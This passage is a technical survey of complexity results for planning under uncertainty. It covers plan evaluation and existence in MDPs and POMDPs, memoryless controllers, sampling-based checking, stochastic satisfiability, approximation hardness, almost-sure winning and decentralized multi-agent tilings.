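| Type of plan | Evaluate, listed model | Exists, listed model | Evaluate, succinct model | Exists, succinct model |
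|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Branching, without loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| With loops | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Partly ordered, best order | NP | NP | NP^PP | NP^PP |
| Partly ordered, average order | PP | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Partly ordered, worst order | coNP | NP | coNP^PP | NP^PP |
| Any strategy, polynomially many steps | – | P | – | PSPACE |
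| Any strategy, no limit on steps | – | P | – | EXPTIME |

The last two rows have no entries for evaluation because the strategy may be too long to hand over. Some succinct environments have no good strategy with a polynomial-size description.

Evaluating a plan with loops is PSPACE-complete even when the environment is deterministic and the plan repeats a single action. That action can simulate one step of a computer with polynomial memory, and evaluation is hard because such a computer may run for exponentially many steps before it halts. Deciding whether a good looping plan exists is no harder, since an algorithm with polynomial memory can try every small plan in turn.

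In two rows of the table, evaluating a plan in a listed model appears to be harder than deciding whether a good one exists, or at least hard in a different way. A partly ordered plan fixes the order of some steps and leaves the rest open. One such plan for the sand castle has three digs and two attempts to build, with at least two digs before each attempt. It succeeds with probability 0.656 if all the digging comes first and 0.672 if the player makes an attempt before the third dig. The average over the six permitted orders of the individual steps is about 0.661. For larger plans, computing this average requires counting over a huge number of orders, which is why evaluation is PP-complete. Deciding whether a good plan exists is only NP-complete, because if the average beats the threshold, at least one order does too, and that order can serve as the certificate.

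How the plan is written down also matters, because a short program that computes the next action may represent a plan with exponentially many branches. Littman and colleagues show that evaluating such a plan is still PP-complete as long as each run has polynomial length. Their results also apply when states are hidden, because their plans need not use the whole state. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) compares evaluating a given strategy with deciding whether a good enough one exists, for processes that run for a limited time. It varies what the controller sees, how succinct the model is and what type of strategy is allowed. Almost every version is complete for a known complexity class, including several for NP^PP.

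All of this assumes that only chance remains once the strategy is fixed. If there is also an opponent who sees the state, the checker has to solve the opponent's planning problem, as with Condon's certificates. In a succinct model, the complexity of evaluation is then PSPACE for polynomially many steps and EXPTIME without a step limit (the last two rows of the table).

### The best small controller for a hidden state

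The best strategy for a POMDP may need unlimited memory, so researchers often look for the best small one instead. A memoryless controller chooses its action from the latest signal alone. Deciding whether some deterministic memoryless controller meets a threshold is NP-complete. The controller serves as the certificate, and it can be checked by solving linear equations. Randomised controllers can do much better, but their threshold problem is harder to classify.

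A construction by Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, shows why. In its smallest version, a player is locked in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each step costs 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. Each room has its own key, and the player tries one key per step but cannot tell the rooms apart or remember which key came last. If the player tries the first key with probability p and the discount factor is 0.8, the expected total cost is

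½ · [ 1 / (1 − 0.8(1 − p)) + 2 / (1 − 0.8p) ].

Always trying the second key has a cost of 3.5. The best randomised choice is p = (6√2 − 7)/4, or about 0.371, which lowers the cost to about 2.43. This probability is irrational, as in the game of heads and tails. A player with two memory states could try the second key and then the first, for a cost of 1.9.

For any fixed p, the checker only has to solve linear equations, but the equations stop being linear when p is unknown. Let x(s) be the discounted share of time that the player spends in state s, and π(a) the probability of action a. The cost and the equations for x(s) contain products x(s) · π(a) of two unknowns. An ordinary MDP avoids these products because the player can choose a separate probability for each action in each state, whereas a player who sees nothing must use the same probabilities in every state.

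With n rooms that cost c₁, …, cₙ per step, and a suitable discount factor, the lowest possible cost is proportional to (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². A threshold question about the controller can therefore encode whether a sum of square roots is at most a given integer d. This can be hard to decide numerically because the sum and d may agree to a great many decimal places before they differ. Vlassis and colleagues noted that theorists had recognised the difficulty for at least 35 years. A proof that the controller problem is in NP would also show that the square-root problem is in NP.

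The controller problem is also NP-hard. The proof uses an environment in which each action names a vertex of a graph, and the player is penalized whenever two successive choices are the same vertex or neighbours. The player draws each choice independently from one fixed distribution. The best distribution picks uniformly from a largest set of vertices in which no two are neighbours. If that set has k vertices, two successive choices incur a penalty with probability 1/k. Computing the lowest possible average penalty therefore also gives k, and finding k is a well-known NP-hard problem.

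The best upper bound that Vlassis and colleagues could give was PSPACE. The threshold problem amounts to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities, which a 1988 algorithm can do in polynomial memory. In October 2026 the OpenAI Math Collection placed a larger family of problems in the counting hierarchy, which consists of PP, PP with a PP subroutine, and so on through any fixed number of layers, all within PSPACE. The larger family is that of deciding existential–universal sentences, which state that there are real numbers x such that a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers y. *Oracle Separations for ℝPH* (2025) sets out a hierarchy of such problems by the number of alternations between "there exist" and "for all", with these sentences at its second level.

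The controller problem uses only the "there exist" part, so it is now in the counting hierarchy too and cannot be PSPACE-complete unless the counting hierarchy equals PSPACE. The same applies to the exact threshold question for games with simultaneous moves, which Asadi and Chatterjee had expressed in the same form. The "for all" part covers questions about robustness, such as whether some randomised controller for the tiger problem meets a threshold for every hearing accuracy between 80% and 90%.

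The new bound does not provide a short certificate, but in practice a checker often does not need the exact optimum. In the two-room example, rounding p to 0.37 raises the cost by less than 0.00001. If some controller beats the threshold by a margin, its probabilities can be rounded to a polynomial number of digits and the rounded controller will still meet the threshold, which a checker can confirm by solving linear equations. The square roots matter only when the threshold is very close to the optimum.

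### What simulated runs can establish

A similar margin helps with succinct models, where exact evaluation is a counting problem but simulation is easy. Littman and colleagues point out that a program can generate the next state by setting each variable in turn with a suitably biased coin flip. A checker can then run the strategy many times and record how often it succeeds.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs required. The probability that the observed success rate in n independent runs differs from the true one by at least ε is at most 2 · e^(−2nε²). To be within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, the checker sets this bound to 0.001 and needs n = ln(2000) / (2 · 0.01²), or about 38,000 runs. This number does not depend on the number of states, so it is the same even for a model with 2^50 states. At one second per run, the test takes less than eleven hours.

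Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. Distinguishing a success probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + 2^(−50) would take more than 10^30 runs, so sampling does not contradict the PP-completeness of exact evaluation. Sampling also requires short runs, because a looping plan in a succinct model may succeed only after exponentially many steps, and a checker who stops a run earlier cannot know whether the plan would have succeeded.

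Testing can easily miss large but rare losses. A player who waits for a lead of three in the tiger problem opens the wrong door about once in 183 rounds. The chance that this never happens in 100 test rounds is about 58%, and the checker would then record an average reward of 10 for opening a door when the true average is 9.4.

A checker can test the claim that a strategy almost never fails by running it many times. A strategy that fails with probability q gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − q)^n. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million or more at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05 when q is one in a million. That takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or 35 days at one second per run. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs. The checker must fix the number of runs and allowed failures in advance, because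 anyone who keeps restarting the test will eventually pass it. The checker must also generate the random events itself, because an untrusted source could run the strategy 10 million times and hand over only the successful logs.

Sampling one strategy also provides no evidence that it is optimal. A checker could sample its competitors as well, but there are usually too many. The four-step tiger problem has 14 million plans, and a checker would need about 120,000 runs of each to be 99.9% confident that every estimated value is off by at most 1% of the range of possible rewards. The ten-step problem has 3^1,023 plans. Proving optimality requires an argument that covers all plans at once, such as the table of upper bounds. Similarly, runs against one opponent do not bound the damage that a different opponent could do.

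Simulated runs also depend on the simulator being right. Suppose the player hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time in the simulator but only 65% of the time in reality. Waiting for a lead of two earns about 4.0 per round in the simulator but loses about 18.4 in reality, because the player opens the wrong door 22% of the time and has to listen longer. More runs would only estimate the wrong number more precisely, and solving the linear equations would give the same wrong answer because they use the same model. A checker can treat the accuracy as an unknown and calculate the total as a function of it. For the lead-of-two rule, the total stays above 3 for every accuracy from 84% upwards but falls to about 2.8 at 83%.

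## Games against nature and planning over a fixed number of steps

Solving linear equations or simulating runs can check a strategy only if the strategy has a short description, and one that reacts to events may not. The theory of games against nature, which Papadimitriou began, shows that short proofs of what a player using such a strategy can achieve are unlikely to exist in general, even when play ends after a limited number of moves. The same difficulty arises when the state is hidden, even in models small enough to list state by state and even if approximate answers are acceptable.

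### Playing against a coin

Stochastic satisfiability is the threshold problem for Papadimitriou's formula game, in which a player and a fair coin take turns setting the variables. Suppose the player chooses x, the coin sets y, and the player then sees y and chooses z. The formula has three clauses, all of which must hold for the player to win:

(x or y), (not x or z), (not y or not z).

| x | y | Best choice of z | Clauses that hold |
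|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | either | 2 |
| true | false | true | 3 |
| false | true | false | 3 |
| false | false | either | 2 |

Whichever value the player chooses for x, the player wins on one result of the coin and loses on the other, so the probability of winning is 1/2. The exact wording of the threshold therefore matters, because the player can meet a threshold of "at least 1/2" but not one of "more than 1/2".

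The order of the moves matters too. If the coin landed before the player chose x, the player could always win by setting x and z to the opposite of y. An opponent who set y after seeing x could always beat the player by copying x.

A player's chances against an opponent who chooses moves by flipping a coin are at least as good as against one who plays to win. But for a polynomial number of moves, the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete against either opponent. Games that the player must win with certainty show why. A strategy wins with probability 1 against the coin only if it beats every possible sequence of flips, and in that case it also beats every opponent who plays to win. The player can therefore guarantee a win against one kind of opponent exactly when they can against the other.

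To replace certainty with a threshold of 1/2, we add one more coin that must land heads for the player to win. This halves the probability of winning, so the player can reach 1/2 only if the original game was a certain win. In the three-variable game, the extra coin lowers the value from 1/2 to 1/4, so the answer is "no". This agrees with the result against a clever opponent, where the player loses.

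For some formulas, games against the coin are harder to analyse than games against a clever opponent. If every clause has only two variables, as in the example, fast algorithms can decide whether the player beats a clever opponent. But the probability of beating the coin depends on how many sequences of flips the player wins, and the threshold problem for these formulas is still PSPACE-complete.

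A program can solve the game in polynomial memory by exploring one sequence of moves at a time. It needs to store only the current setting and one partial result per variable, although it may still take exponential time. *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability* (Littman, 1999) describes a program that uses the threshold to skip some of this work. If one value of a player's variable meets the threshold, the program can ignore the other, but it usually has to explore both values of a random variable.

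Littman ran the program on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables and varied the number of clauses and the threshold. At their hardest settings, formulas with only random variables took the most work, more than formulas that alternated between the player and the coin. Yet the problem with only random variables, Majsat, is in PP, which lies inside PSPACE, the class of the alternating problem. A problem's complexity class is therefore a poor guide to how long a random instance of this size takes to solve.

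If every true claim that a player can reach the threshold had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE. The same would follow if every true claim that no strategy reaches it had one, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can reverse its final answer, which makes PSPACE closed under complement. A checker who can question a prover can verify both kinds of claim, since interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE.

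### Drawing a clause in secret

A model that recorded every setting of the variables in a formula game would be far too large to list. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis avoid this in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* by hiding part of the state from the player. Their environment draws one clause of the formula at random, as in the NP-completeness proof for small plans, but the clause is hidden from the player. The player and the coin then set the variables in order, and the player sees each setting. At the end, the penalty is 1 if the hidden clause is false and 0 if it is true.

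The environment's state only needs to record the clause, the next variable, the latest setting and whether any setting so far has made the clause true. For 400 clauses and 100 variables, this takes about 400 × 100 × 2 × 2 = 160,000 states, which a computer can easily list. The player may need to remember all the earlier settings, even though the state doesn't record them.

A strategy with an expected cost of zero must make every clause true for every sequence of coin flips, because the environment might have drawn any clause and each sequence has a positive probability. Such a strategy therefore exists exactly when the player could win the formula game against a clever opponent. In the three-variable example, the best strategy leaves one of the three clauses false half the time, so the lowest expected cost is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

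The clause has to stay secret because a player who knew it could satisfy only that clause and reduce the cost in this example to zero.

The reduction shows that finite-horizon planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard. To show that it is also in PSPACE, we need an algorithm that computes the best expected reward in polynomial memory. Let h be a history of actions and signals, and let w(h, s) be the probability that these actions produce these signals and leave the environment in state s. The algorithm computes

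W(h) = max over actions a of [ Σ w(h, s) · R(s, a) + Σ W(h, a, o) ],

where the first sum is over states s and the second over signals o. When no steps remain, W(h) is zero. After each signal, the algorithm updates the weights w with the belief formula but leaves out the division. In the tiger problem, one sound from the left gives weights of 0.425 and 0.075, which add up to 0.5, the probability of hearing that sound. The best expected reward from the start is W of the empty history.

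Without the division, each step adds only a limited number of digits to the weights. The algorithm explores one history at a time, so it stores one list of weights for each step of the current history. Its memory is therefore polynomial as long as the number of steps is. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, it stores about 100,000 numbers. But if there are two actions and two signals, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, histories to explore, so the algorithm would never finish in practice.

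Littman notes that the problem stays PSPACE-complete in a succinct model. The full list of weights may then be exponentially long, but the algorithm can recompute each weight as needed by summing the probabilities of all paths to the corresponding state.

### Preparing a controller in advance

Suppose a controller has a file of polynomial length, prepared for a particular POMDP with no limit on computation time. During play, the controller reads the file and the signals so far, and has polynomial time to choose each action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no controller of this kind can act optimally in every POMDP, whatever the files contain.

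The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their definitions, over strings of polynomial length. NP is on the first level because its definition uses a single "there is". On the second level, the definition has the form "there is a string such that, for all other strings, the check succeeds". The hierarchy collapses if some fixed number of alternations is enough for every problem in it, but most theorists think no such number exists.

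If suitable files existed, the player could win a formula game against a clever opponent exactly when some file lets the controller make the formula true for every sequence of coin flips. Running the controller on one sequence takes polynomial time, so deciding whether such a file exists is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The formula game is PSPACE-complete, so all of PSPACE would be on that level too. The argument only requires the file to exist, so it holds however long the file took to prepare.

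Many individual POMDPs have small optimal controllers. Five memory states are enough for the repeating tiger problem, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) describes a maze that needs only one bit of memory. But a small controller is not always a complete certificate. If the controller is a program whose memory can be in exponentially many states, the checker cannot list them all and solve the linear equations. A single sequence of flips on which the controller fails is a short proof that its cost is above zero, but confirming that the cost is zero requires ruling out every such sequence.

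Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem is only NP-complete for a player who receives no signals. It is still hard because the player may have to set all the variables in the secret-clause game. The player's fixed list of actions is a short certificate for a "yes" answer, but "no" answers have no short certificates in general unless NP equals coNP.

A fixed list of actions also proves a lower bound on the expected reward available to a player who receives signals, since that player could ignore them. This bound is often too weak to be useful. In a single round of the tiger problem, a player who ignores the sounds can do no better than open a door at once, for an expected reward of −45. A player who listens until the tiger has been heard three more times behind one door than the other, and then opens the other door, has an expected reward of about 5.2.

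### Whether approximate answers are easier

In games with simultaneous moves, approximate values have short certificates even though exact ones may not. The reductions above leave open whether approximate values also have short certificates here. A player who fails on only one of 2^30 sequences of flips, and for only one of 400 clauses, has an expected cost of about 2 × 10^(−12). An algorithm with a small error could not distinguish this from zero.

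Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues closed this gap in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* by studying a debate in which one debater argues that the answer to a PSPACE problem is "yes" and the other writes only random bits. A referee flips a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits from the transcript. If the answer is "yes", the first debater can make the referee accept every time. If it is "no", the referee accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the first debater writes.

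Condon and colleagues start from the known interactive proof for PSPACE, in which each round replaces one claim with another that is easier to check. A referee who read only a few rounds could easily miss where a dishonest debater cheated, so they make the debater repeat all earlier claims in every round. A false claim then usually either survives until the last round, where the referee can calculate the truth, or causes contradictions in at least half of the rounds. The referee reads the last round and one random earlier round. A special encoding lets the referee read only a few bits instead of whole rounds.

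The referee flips so few coins that there are only polynomially many possible spot checks. Each check involves a constant number of bits, so a constant number of clauses can express when it passes. The player sets the variables for the debater's bits, and coin flips set the variables for the random bits. If the answer is "yes", the player can satisfy every clause. If it is "no", at least two-thirds of the spot checks fail on average, and each failure makes at least one clause false. With ten clauses per check, for example, the player would satisfy at most 14/15 of the clauses on average, or about 93%.

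This average is also the player's chance of satisfying a clause drawn in secret. If satisfying it earns a reward of 1, the best expected reward in the three-variable example is 5/6. For the formulas of Condon and colleagues, it is either 1 or at most some constant below 1. Approximating the value of a finite-horizon POMDP closely enough to tell these cases apart is therefore PSPACE-hard. Rougher approximations of this game's value can be easy to compute. A player who sets every variable at random satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so an answer of 7/8 is off by at most a factor of 8/7.

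Repeating the game rules out the rougher approximations for POMDPs in general. For a player without signals, Lusena and colleagues take a formula with m clauses and string together m² rounds of the secret-clause game, with a reward of 1 only for passing every round. If the formula is satisfiable, the player can pass them all with certainty. Otherwise, the player fails each round with probability at least 1/m. With ten clauses, the chance of passing all 100 rounds is then at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. An algorithm that always found a strategy worth at least 1% of the best one could therefore solve an NP-complete problem. Repetition also works for a player with signals. If one round has a value of at most 14/15, the chance of passing 100 rounds is at most about 0.1%.

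Lusena and colleagues prove their result for players with signals differently. They start from a game against nature that the player can win either almost always or almost never. Once all n variables have values, the environment goes through the formula and makes the player repeat the values, because it cannot store them all. To discourage lying, the environment secretly picks one variable and one value for it before the round begins. If the variable receives the other value, the round ends without a reward. Otherwise, the environment can detect a lie about that variable, and a player caught lying earns nothing in any later round.

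An honest player in a winnable game earns 2 in almost half of the rounds, which averages nearly 1 per round. In an unwinnable game, lying gains less than 1 per round and each time has a probability of at least 1/(2n) of ending all future rewards, so it adds at most 2n in total on average. Suppose there are n = 50 variables and 10,000 rounds, and the best chance of winning the original game is either above 1 − 2^(−10) or below 2^(−10). The most the player can earn on average is then above 9,990 in the first case and below 110 in the second. By adjusting these numbers, Lusena and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best value to within any fixed factor unless P equals PSPACE.

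Other weak guarantees are hard to obtain too. An algorithm that always came within 5 points of the best total reward could be brought within 0.005 by multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 beforehand and dividing its answer by 1,000. Lusena and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a deterministic memoryless controller at least as good as the average one unless P equals NP. They use an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the controller's choices satisfy a formula and 0 otherwise. If one controller in a million succeeds, the average reward is one millionth, and only the successful controllers do at least that well.

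The gap is even wider for the probability of satisfying a whole formula. As Feigenbaum explains, the proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof produces games that the player can win either with certainty or with only exponentially small probability. Condon and colleagues transfer this kind of gap to more familiar problems. In one, a traveller must cross a network in which each link may fail with a probability that depends on the traveller's position. Approximating the best chance of reaching the destination is PSPACE-hard, even if the answer may be wrong by an exponentially large factor.

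Their other examples include a version of Mah-Jongg solitaire with any number of tiles, in which the player removes matching pairs to uncover hidden tiles. They build layouts in which satisfying more clauses uncovers more tiles, and the player can win only after finding certain sets of them. The chance of finding a particular set of 20 hidden tiles is about 1% if 80% of the hidden tiles are uncovered, and about 12% if 90% are. A modest difference in the number of satisfied clauses therefore produces a large difference in the probability of winning.

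These gaps rule out short certificates for rough claims as well as exact ones. NP would equal PSPACE if every game that the player can always win had a short proof that its value is at least 1/2, and no game with a value below 1% had a proof that passed the same check. The same would follow from short proofs of upper bounds for the games with values below 1%. So unless NP equals PSPACE, the intervals that work for simultaneous moves have no general counterpart here.

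The gap also strengthens the theorem about prepared controllers. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some games that the player can always win have no fast, polynomial-size controller that wins at least half the time. If every such game had one, a randomised checker could test the controller by simulating the game with its own coin flips. Every PSPACE problem would then have short certificates for "yes" that a randomised checker could confirm, and the hierarchy would again collapse.

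These results all concern worst cases. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms find nearly optimal strategies for many POMDPs. They also describe a large class for which approximation is provably easier, in which at most a fixed number of states can produce the same signal. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko showed in 1996 that for this class a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to within an additive constant. The secret-clause game is outside this class because each signal is compatible with every clause, and the number of clauses grows with the formula.

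## Exponential-time hardness, and agents with separate information

Planning over a fixed number of steps stays within PSPACE because a program can explore one line of play at a time and a single player receives all the signals. The complexity rises to EXPTIME when a succinctly described game has no step limit, or when a player who cannot see the state must win with probability 1 over unlimited play. It rises to NEXP when several agents receive separate signals.

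### Succinct models without a step limit

In Papadimitriou's formula game, the player or the coin sets each variable once, so a game with 50 variables lasts 50 moves. If the rules let them change variables repeatedly, play can pass through 2^50 settings, and a program that stores one line of play at a time may run out of memory on the first line. Listing all the settings and solving the resulting MDP by linear programming still works, but takes exponential time.

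Some of these games do need that much time. Every problem in EXPTIME reduces to deciding who wins a game of unlimited length between two fully informed players, where each position is a setting of polynomially many variables. If a coin replaces the opponent, a player who can wait forever may eventually get a run of flips that a clever opponent would never allow. To prevent this, the rules can use extra variables as a counter and make the player lose after, say, 2^60 moves. A player who can beat the clever opponent needs at most one move per position, so the limit doesn't affect that player. With the limit in place, every complete sequence of flips has a positive probability, so winning with certainty again means beating all of them.

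The result does not depend much on how the designer writes the rules. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) represents each action by a circuit of logic gates that computes the probability of moving from one given state to another. Common planning formats translate into such circuits in polynomial time, and a machine that can solve PP problems can translate the circuits back. Completeness for EXPTIME therefore carries over between formats.

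Lusena and colleagues proved that even approximating the best value of a succinct MDP to within any fixed additive error is EXPTIME-hard. Since P provably differs from EXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this.

A good strategy may also be too long to give to a verifier. If every succinct MDP that met its threshold had a good strategy in the form of a polynomial-size circuit, an algorithm could try all such circuits and evaluate each one in polynomial memory, so EXPTIME would equal PSPACE. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) similarly concludes that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some succinct MDPs have optimal strategies that are too long to write out even in compressed form.

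A very long horizon can have the same effect even when the model lists every state. A horizon of a billion steps takes only 30 binary digits to write down. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) shows that finding an optimal strategy for a horizon written in binary is EXPTIME-hard. Unrolling the MDP produces exponentially many layers, although each layer has polynomially many states. With a discount and an infinite horizon, the same MDP can be solved in polynomial time, because linear programming finds an optimal action for each state, and that action stays the same at every step.

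### Winning with probability 1 when the state is hidden

No algorithm can decide in general whether a player who cannot observe the state directly can reach a target with probability at least 1/2, but the question is decidable if the required probability is 1, which is called almost-sure winning. The exact probabilities then don't matter, and the player only needs to track the belief support, the set of states that are still possible given the signals so far. After action a and signal o, a state s′ is in the new support if a can lead to s′ from some state in the old support and s′ can produce o.

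In the tiger problem, both doors stay in the support however often the player listens, because any sequence of sounds is possible wherever the tiger is. So no strategy would open the safe door with probability 1, even if signals were right 99.9% of the time instead of 85%.

A model with n states has up to 2^n − 1 supports, which is more than a billion for 30 states. An algorithm can list them all and repeatedly delete any support containing a state from which no sequence of allowed actions can reach the target. An action is allowed at a support if every signal that could follow leads to a support still on the list. From any support that remains when the deletions end, a player who chooses at random among the allowed actions has, at every point, at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps. The chance of never reaching it is therefore zero.

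This takes exponential time, and Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) proved in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. To see why it is so hard, suppose the player must simulate a computer with 100 memory cells, stating at each step the content of the cell being read. The environment secretly picks one cell at the start and tracks only that cell, so any false statement has a positive probability of losing the game. With 10 control states and two symbols, the model needs about 100 × 100 × 10 × 2 = 200,000 states, although the computer's memory has 2^100 possible contents. The player makes some of the computer's choices and coin flips determine the rest, as in the succinct game, and a counter in the memory ends every run. To win with probability 1, the player must track the whole memory. Chatterjee and colleagues show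 that exponential memory is sometimes necessary and always sufficient.

Deciding whether a player can reach a target with positive probability is easy, because a player who picks actions at random follows any given path with positive probability, so a single path to the target is a short certificate. Deciding whether a player can stay safe forever with positive probability is EXPTIME-complete, and supports alone can give the wrong answer. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, play moves from state 0 to state 1 or state 2, which look the same to the player. State 1 can lead to the unsafe state 3, but state 2 is safe forever, so play stays safe with positive probability. An algorithm that treated supports as the states of an MDP would assign a fixed chance of moving from {1, 2} to {3} at every step, and would wrongly return that play reaches state 3 with probability 1. The correct method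 looks for a single state from which the player could stay safe with probability 1, and checks that the player has a positive probability of reaching it safely.

Parity objectives can express a wide range of tasks that never end, such as returning to a charging station again and again. A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. If the player may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide for every parity objective whether the player can win almost surely. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the player is limited to finite-memory strategies. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that it remains EXPTIME-complete in POMDPs that disclose the state from time to time.

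Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014), in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, proved the same bound for games with an opponent who sees everything, where the best earlier algorithm took doubly exponential time. They replace each random move with a short exchange between the opponent and a helper who sees the state and is on the player's side. This removes chance without changing who wins, and makes the game only polynomially larger. Checking a finite-memory strategy for such a game means solving the opponent's MDP, whose states are pairs of a game state and a memory state. This is fast relative to the length of the strategy, but the strategy may need exponential memory.

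### Hidden information and memory in two-player games

Hidden information can make a game exponentially harder to decide, even without chance. In 1984 Reif showed that deciding whether a player with partial information can beat a fully informed opponent is EXPTIME-complete when the input lists the game's positions explicitly. The same question takes polynomial time when both players have full information. For succinctly described games, hiding information from the player raises the complexity from EXPTIME to doubly exponential time, 2^(2^p(n)) for a polynomial p.

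Chance creates further difficulties for a player who cannot randomise. Suppose the locks in the earlier example of two rooms with different keys are rusty, so that even the right key works only half the time. A failed attempt then leaves both rooms in the support. A deterministic player who looks only at the support will try the same key forever, and will never get out if it is the wrong one. Alternating the keys works with probability 1 but requires remembering the last key tried. Choosing a key at random each time also works with probability 1 and requires no memory.

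The table gives Chatterjee and Doyen's results on the memory needed to reach a target with probability 1. The randomised player can see which action the coin flips selected.

| Who sees the state | Randomised player | Deterministic player |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opponent | Exponential | Exponential |
| Only the player | None | Non-elementary |
| Neither | Exponential | At least non-elementary, but finite |

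"Non-elementary" means that the memory grows like a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height increases with the size of the game. A player who sees more needs more memory than one who sees less because the extra information lets the player win from more positions, and the strategies for these positions are harder to carry out. Chatterjee and Doyen also found that a randomised player who cannot see which action was selected may need non-elementary memory when neither side sees the state. This contradicted an earlier published claim that the support was enough.

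A memoryless strategy can be hard to check even though its description is short. If only the player sees the state, fixing the player's strategy leaves the opponent with a POMDP. The checker must then decide whether the opponent can avoid the target forever with positive probability. This is the safety problem, which is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time checker can confirm in general that such a strategy wins from its description alone.

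### Two agents and one enormous tiling

In a Dec-POMDP, the agents share a reward, but each sees only its own signals. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the threshold problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. This is true even if the agents' signals together always reveal the state. In that case, agents who could pool their signals would face an ordinary MDP, so the hardness comes entirely from their not sharing them.

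The proof starts from a tiling problem. An instance consists of a set of tile types, the pairs of types that may sit side by side, the pairs that may sit one above the other, and a grid size n in binary. The problem is to decide whether the n × n grid can be filled using only permitted pairs, with tile type 0 in the corner. The problem is NEXP-complete because successive rows can represent successive steps of an exponentially long computation. If n is 2^50, each position has a 100-bit address and a complete tiling has 2^100 tiles.

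The environment cannot store a tiling of that size, or even a single address. It tests the agents in five phases:

1. It picks one bit of each agent's address to remember, and fixes the value of that bit.
2. It generates the rest of both addresses at random, reveals one address to each agent bit by bit, and forgets everything except the two chosen bits.
3. It asks each agent which tile belongs at the agent's address.
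4. It makes the agents repeat their addresses, bit by bit, and works out whether the two positions are the same, adjacent or farther apart.
5. It checks that the tiles match if the positions are the same, and that they obey the rules if the positions are adjacent.

The team loses 1 point for any failure, and the threshold is 0, so the agents must never risk a failure. For n = 2^50, the whole test takes 204 steps. If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand and pass every time.

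An example shows why the agents cannot pass without a valid tiling. Suppose every tile is black or white, and the only pair allowed side by side is black on the left and white on the right. No grid with three or more columns has a valid tiling, because a tile in the second column would have to be white to suit its left neighbour and black to suit its right neighbour. A single player who knew both addresses could still pass by answering "black" for the left position and "white" for the right one. An agent that knows only its own position, in the second column, has to commit to one colour, which will be wrong for one of the two neighbours.

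The agents cannot gain by misreporting their addresses either. Neither agent knows which of its bits the environment remembers, so every lie is penalized with positive probability. The agents also choose their tiles before the environment compares the addresses, so the comparison cannot influence their answers.

The agents' signals together have to determine the state, so each agent must see the remembered bit of the other's address. If this bit differs from the same bit of its own address, the agent knows that the positions differ. Bernstein and colleagues therefore reconstruct the tiling only from answers given when the two bits match. In that case the agent cannot rule out that the other agent has the same address, so its answer can depend only on the position.

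Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* gives a simpler test that does not need the agents to repeat anything. The test gives the two agents either the same address or adjacent ones. Two consecutive binary numbers start with the same digits, then the smaller has a 0 where the larger has a 1, and any remaining digits are all 1s in the smaller and all 0s in the larger. For example, 5 and 6 are 0101 and 0110. The environment can generate such a pair digit by digit by keeping track of where it is in this pattern.

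Occasional communication does not lower the worst-case complexity. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) studies agents who can share information at some steps and shows that the problem is still NEXP-complete, because the model includes cases where they never share anything. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that limiting memory lowers the complexity, making the problem NP-complete if each agent's action depends only on its latest signal. The agents' strategies are then short lists, which a checker can evaluate together in polynomial time.

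### Competing teams

Goldsmith and Mundhenk study games in which a second team opposes the first. They ask whether the first team has strategies that give each member a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. For teams of two or more, they prove that this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time with a subroutine for NP problems.

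The machine guesses the first team's complete plans and writes out the game that remains, with a separate state for every history. In this exponentially large game, a counter-plan for the second team is a list with one action per history. Deciding whether a successful counter-plan exists is therefore an NP problem on the written-out game, and the subroutine solves it in one step.

The hardness proof uses two tilings. The first team must know a valid tiling whose last row cannot be the first row of any valid tiling. The second team tries to produce a tiling that starts with that row. The first team earns 1 point for a valid tiling but loses that point if the second team succeeds. Each team needs at least two members because a single player would see both addresses and could invent suitable tiles during play. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the complexity for a single player against a single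 opponent.

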